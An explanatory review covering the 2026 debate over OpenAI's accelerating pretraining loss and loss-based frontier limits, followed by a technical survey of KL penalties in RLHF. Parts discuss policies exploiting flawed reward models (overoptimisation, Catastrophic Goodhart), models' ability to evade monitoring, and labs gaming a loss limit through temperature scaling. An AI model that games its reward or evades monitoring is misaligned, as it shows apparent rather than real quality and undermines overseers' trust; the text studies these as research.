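*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes 13 models that OpenAI had tested on a fixed held-out set from its own codebase. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

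Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the ratio ranges from four to ten, depending on the method. Even a factor of four is a speedup, whereas the scaling laws imply a slowdown when resources grow steadily, so either resources grew much faster or the methods improved. The dates on the chart do not show which happened, and Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute.

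Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. A tokenizer that splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens raises the loss per token by about 5% if the total loss is unchanged, which would move a model from 0.91 to 0.96. This error could hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it could not create a sharp fall two years later unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

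According to the same post, OpenAI admits that its held-out set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. The post calls his explanation possible but doubtful. A small set makes the height of the curve uncertain, but it matters less for the differences between models, because all of them are tested on the same files and an unusually hard file raises every score.

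Loss on a fixed test set is an even less reliable measure of progress if the training data keep changing. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in small training runs. They did not compare the results by loss on one fixed dataset, because a model can lower that loss simply by training on similar text. They used benchmark scores instead and found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If progress at frontier laboratories has similar sources, part of the fall in OpenAI's loss may come from training data that look more like OpenAI's code. The fall would then reflect real progress at predicting code but overstate general progress.

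Even if the break is real, it may reflect OpenAI's earlier troubles more than the speed of the field. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw does not insist that this is true, but treats it as the default explanation until someone offers a better one. Anthropic's curve, published on 4 December, gives it some support. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly, partly because it had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Catching up would therefore explain some of the break at OpenAI, but not the milder acceleration at Anthropic.

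### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and later co-founded Anthropic, published that second curve as part of an answer to Pachocki. Under the proposal, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises it, each laboratory would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached some milestone. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

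First, it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

| Model | Loss (nats per token) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
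| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both conventional chatbots, and GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and the higher score. The models o1 and o3, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, score 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. A limit on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's own models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives something like a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound.

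Loss and capability indices have also followed different trends over time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links an earlier acceleration in its index to the arrival of reasoning models, but OpenAI's loss barely moved during that period. When the loss began to fall steeply in 2026, neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR showed a change in trend.

On 5 December, three METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. According to Techkoll's account of the note, models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how well they use additional output tokens, such as written-out reasoning. The indices let models write as much as they need, so scores depend on both skills, while a base model's loss reflects only how well it predicts each token. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from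 better prediction at some times and from better use of additional tokens at others.

This fits the table well, but it fits 2026 less well. For the indices to stay on trend while prediction improved several times faster, the gains from longer reasoning would have had to slow down at about the same time. That is possible, but the indices may also respond only weakly to loss at this level. Tests that fix the number of output tokens could help to distinguish between these two explanations.

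According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, the second drawback Kaplan raises is that a laboratory could make its loss look worse without weakening its model, and so easily stay under a limit. Temperature scaling normally lowers the loss of a badly calibrated model, but a laboratory could crudely misuse it to raise the loss of a well-calibrated one. An auditor with access to the model could detect this by rescaling the logits. It would be harder to object if the laboratory moved most of its code from pretraining to a later stage, because there may be good reasons to do so.

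The third drawback is that if only pretraining is limited, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. 凤凰网 adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that companies could also use a pause to find better training methods and move faster once it ended.

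Kaplan would therefore track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the laboratories would check the figures. Kaplan connects these measures to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company whose new model would advance the frontier should wait a set number of days after training it before using it for AI research.

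The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Pachocki's limits were to be based on loss and other measurements, and a rule that limited both loss and capability scores would have covered both GPT-4.5 and o3. Loss also has advantages over capability scores. It has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete, as Lorica observes, and it can be measured before reinforcement learning begins. It also reflects gains in efficiency, which a limit on computing power would miss. Such a limit could miss a lot, since Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

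However, nobody has yet shown how to choose the number. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. A common limit would require a shared test text that stayed out of everyone's training data. Even then, developers would have to know in advance which abilities appear at which loss. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted this for the models on OpenAI's chart. Pachocki's forecast of "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.70 to 0.68 is a prediction of this kind, but the term is too vague to establish what a limit there would prevent.

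## KL divergence as a penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that already writes fluently. The model generates several answers to each prompt, and people choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives every answer a score R. The sigmoid σ of the difference between two answers' scores is the predicted probability that people prefer the first. The reward model is therefore trained as a classifier, with the usual cross-entropy loss, −log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)). The language model, now called the policy, then generates new answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

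Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied this method to GPT-2, with people choosing among four answers rather than two. When they rewarded a model for positive sentiment and nothing else, its output degenerated into strings like "instantly easily easily easily!". The remedy came from Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), who in *Sequence Tutor* trained networks to compose melodies and design molecules. They kept a frozen copy of the pretrained network and penalised the trained one for diverging from it. The objective to maximise is

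J(π) = average reward under π − β KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the policy and π₀ is the frozen copy, or reference model. Each nat of divergence costs β units of reward. This is reverse KL, since it averages over the policy's own answers.

After GPT-2 was trained with the penalty on 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred it to the original in more than 85% of cases. A bug later showed that the penalty can keep text fluent without keeping its content acceptable. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, to which labellers had given very low ratings. The text was still fluent because the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training continued to favour natural language.

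### The best policy under the penalty

The objective has an exact solution, which multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of reward over β and renormalises:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all answers. To see that π* is optimal, take logarithms, solve for R(y) and substitute the result into the objective. It becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

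The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is largest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when π = π*.

Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the second earns a reward, of 1.

| β | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.11 nats |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.47 nats |
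| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 0.00002 | 1.61 nats |

The first answer stays seven times as likely as the third because their rewards are equal. The divergence levels off at −log 0.2 = 1.61 nats, where 0.2 is the probability of the second answer under the reference model.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for the optimal policy π* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(R/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Halving β squares the evidence term, as if the same evidence had arrived twice. Without the penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues therefore regard the penalty as part of the definition of the target, rather than a fix added to reinforcement learning. They concede that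 this view helps little in choosing β.

*AlphaPO* (2025) explains that direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward as β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. The Z terms cancel in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so developers can substitute this expression into the reward model's cross-entropy loss and train the policy directly on the preference pairs.

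### Estimating the penalty from samples

Nobody can sum over all possible answers, so training software estimates the divergence from answers that the policy generates, usually token by token. It computes the ratio r = π₀(y)/π(y) and averages some function of it. Here are three common choices, applied to the policy for β = 1 above, whose true divergence is 0.109 nats:

| Estimator | First or third answer | Second answer | Average | Standard deviation |
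|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 = −log r | −0.30 | 0.70 | 0.109 | 0.49 |
| k2 = (log r)²/2 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.126 | 0.10 |
| k3 = r − 1 − log r | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.109 | 0.07 |

k1 is the definition of KL divergence applied to a single sample. It is right on average but noisy. k3 adds r − 1, which averages zero over the policy's samples and cancels most of the noise. k2 is also steadier than k1, but slightly biased.

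A change in the policy affects the divergence by altering both the ratio for each answer and how often each answer comes up. Although k3 is the most accurate of the three estimates, putting it into the loss and differentiating it captures only the change in the ratios, because the samples have already been drawn.

For k1, only the gradient of log π(y) remains, and it averages zero over the policy's own samples because probabilities always sum to 1. Using k1 in the loss therefore adds noise but no penalty. k2 gives exactly the gradient of reverse KL, even though its value is biased. k3 gives the gradient of forward KL, KL(π₀‖π). For a softmax over whole answers, that gradient is the policy's probability minus the reference probability, which is the same as the cross-entropy gradient with the reference model's probabilities as the labels.

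Using k3 in the loss changes the optimum. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the new one as βπ₀(y)/(λ − R(y)), where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-answer example, the second answer would get 45% instead of 40% at β = 1, and 92% instead of 99.98% at β = 0.1. (For text, k3 applied token by token doesn't even give the exact gradient of forward KL between whole answers, because the preceding tokens come from the policy rather than the reference model.)

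Another option is to subtract the estimate from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Reinforcement learning then treats the estimate as a fixed score and accounts for the change in how often the model gives each answer. With k1, this gives the correct gradient because the omitted part averages to zero.

The gradient error from using k3 in the loss matters more when the policy is far from the model it is compared with. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems and found that k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at the same divergence. The policy had stayed close to the reference model, where forward and reverse KL are nearly equal. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising reverse KL. The smaller model started far from its target, and it made steady progress with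 the correct gradient but hardly any with k3.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss on mathematics problems, using models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried, and putting k1 in the loss destabilised several runs. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, which the popular algorithm GRPO uses, but k1 in the reward scored higher. For Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For the Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%. Part of the gain may come from a weaker penalty, because the same β doesn't restrain the policy equally under forward and reverse KL, and scores fell as β rose.

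In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) recommend putting the KL penalty in the loss rather than the reward when models reason at length. Putting it in the reward penalizes each token for the divergence of every later token, which they found unhelpful over long chains of reasoning. Their own estimators give the correct reverse-KL gradient for each token, and they don't defend k3's gradient.

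### Does the penalty stop a policy from exploiting its reward?

Even a correctly computed penalty measures only how far the policy has moved, not whether it has improved. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when the reward model is flawed. Because human judgements were too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

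The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

gold score = d(a − b log d)

with constants a and b that depend on the proxy. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely improved on chance.

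Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score at any given divergence stayed the same, so the penalty helped no more than stopping early would have. It also raised the proxy score at that divergence, widening the gap between apparent and real quality. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and it comes from models of the GPT-3 generation.

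The same KL divergence can also bring different amounts of improvement under different methods. Picking the best of 1,000 answers by proxy score has a divergence of log 1000 − 999/1000 = 5.9 nats, and reinforcement learning needed far more to achieve a similar improvement. A limit that is safe for one method could therefore be too loose or too strict for another. DPO is still prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fitted DPO-type methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

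There is also a theoretical reason why a small divergence may offer no protection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as true utility plus an error and consider heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are not exponentially rare. Suppose the reference model produces an answer with an error above t with probability 1/t². A policy could produce answers with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases and otherwise behave like the reference model. Its average reward would rise by about 20, with a divergence of only 0.08 nats. If it instead produced errors above a million in 0.001% of cases, the gain would be the same and the divergence would be 0.00015 nats. True utility would hardly change in either case, because the policy would almost always behave like the reference model.

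If the probability instead had a light tail, e⁻ᵗ, the KL divergence of the 1% policy would be about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper bound, then relaxing the penalty raises true utility without limit.

Neither theorem settles what happens in practice. The negative theorem shows that bad policies with high reward and low divergence exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together. The positive theorem assumes independence, which they expect real reward models to violate. They tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores and found one so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of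 KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. These results make the heavy-tailed failure unlikely for those two models, but they don't rule out the ordinary over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

### Loss of diversity

The range of answers a policy covers depends mainly on the strength of the KL penalty and on the scale of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities, according to Shah and colleagues' summary of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2025). The paper challenges the common view that policies keep giving the same answer because of reverse KL, which tends to favour a single peak.

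Under the optimal policy, the odds between two answers equal their odds under the reference model times exp(reward difference/β). If two correct answers earn the same reward and one is 100 times as likely under the reference model, it remains 100 times as likely at every β. Making the two equally likely would take an extra reward of β log 100 for the rarer answer, or 0.46 at β = 0.1. At the same β, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A policy can therefore lose nearly all its diversity even when training finds the exact optimum.

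*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. This guarantee is weak, because at β = 0.1 the third answer in the example still has a nonzero probability but appears about once in 44,000 samples. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that outcomes gain no advantage from being common.

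### When a program can check the answer

For many mathematics and programming tasks, a program can check the answer and give a reward of 1 or 0, so no reward model is needed. Because this reward is bounded, the heavy-tail argument doesn't apply. The checker may still have loopholes, but the case for a penalty is weaker. The penalty also limits how much the policy can improve, especially on problems the reference model rarely solves. At β = 0.1, if the reference model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the optimal policy solves it 96% of the time. If the reference model succeeds once in a million attempts, the optimal policy succeeds only 2% of the time.

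*DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, has no KL penalty in its objective, and *UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in leaving it out. Shah and colleagues say the reasons for the omission are that the policy can explore further and training needs less memory.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), which uses a recipe also known from ProRL, argues for keeping the KL penalty. The penalty kept the policy's output varied and training stable over long runs, and *Scaling Up RL* also credits it with limiting overfitting to spurious rewards. But as the policy moved away from the reference model, the penalty came to dominate the loss and progress slowed. Replacing the reference model from time to time with a recent copy of the policy solved this.

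These resets remove any fixed limit on total drift. If training reached the optimum before each reset, k rounds would multiply the original probabilities by exp(kR/β), exactly as one round with a penalty of β/k would. However, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that, in an RLHF setting, resets did better than a β that shrank on the matching schedule, which in turn did better than a fixed β. Resets may do better because they keep the policy near answers on which the reward model has already proved reliable.

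Practice remained divided in 2026 over whether to use a KL penalty. Zhang and Ba keep the penalty but measure divergence from a moving average of the policy's past weights. This change and their new estimator together raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on an olympiad mathematics benchmark from 50.8% to 53.9%. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) also keeps a penalty, for training without known answers, where the model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. A policy could earn that reward by abandoning its reasoning and always giving the same answer, so the method penalises divergence in the reasoning but not in the final answer. Shah and colleagues note that the training library Prime-RL appears to have removed its KL term.

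Their experiments suggest that the right choice depends on how recently the training data were generated. On a code-reasoning task where the policy learned from its latest answers, training without a penalty worked best. When the answers came from versions of the policy several updates old, as often happens in large runs, training without a penalty could become unstable, and using k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilized it.

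Staying close to the reference model may also reduce forgetting, the loss of old abilities while a model learns new ones. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task alone, predicted how much the model forgot. Reinforcement learning forgot less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains on given answers, but on a simple image task both methods forgot the same amount at a given divergence. Supervised training on answers chosen to minimise the divergence did better than reinforcement learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting.

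*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser relationship between divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. A larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Both studies measured forward KL, whereas the usual penalty is reverse KL. *RL's Razor* also attributes the advantage of reinforcement learning to training on the policy's own answers, which favours solutions close to the original model even without an explicit penalty. The evidence for staying close to the original model is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular way of doing so.
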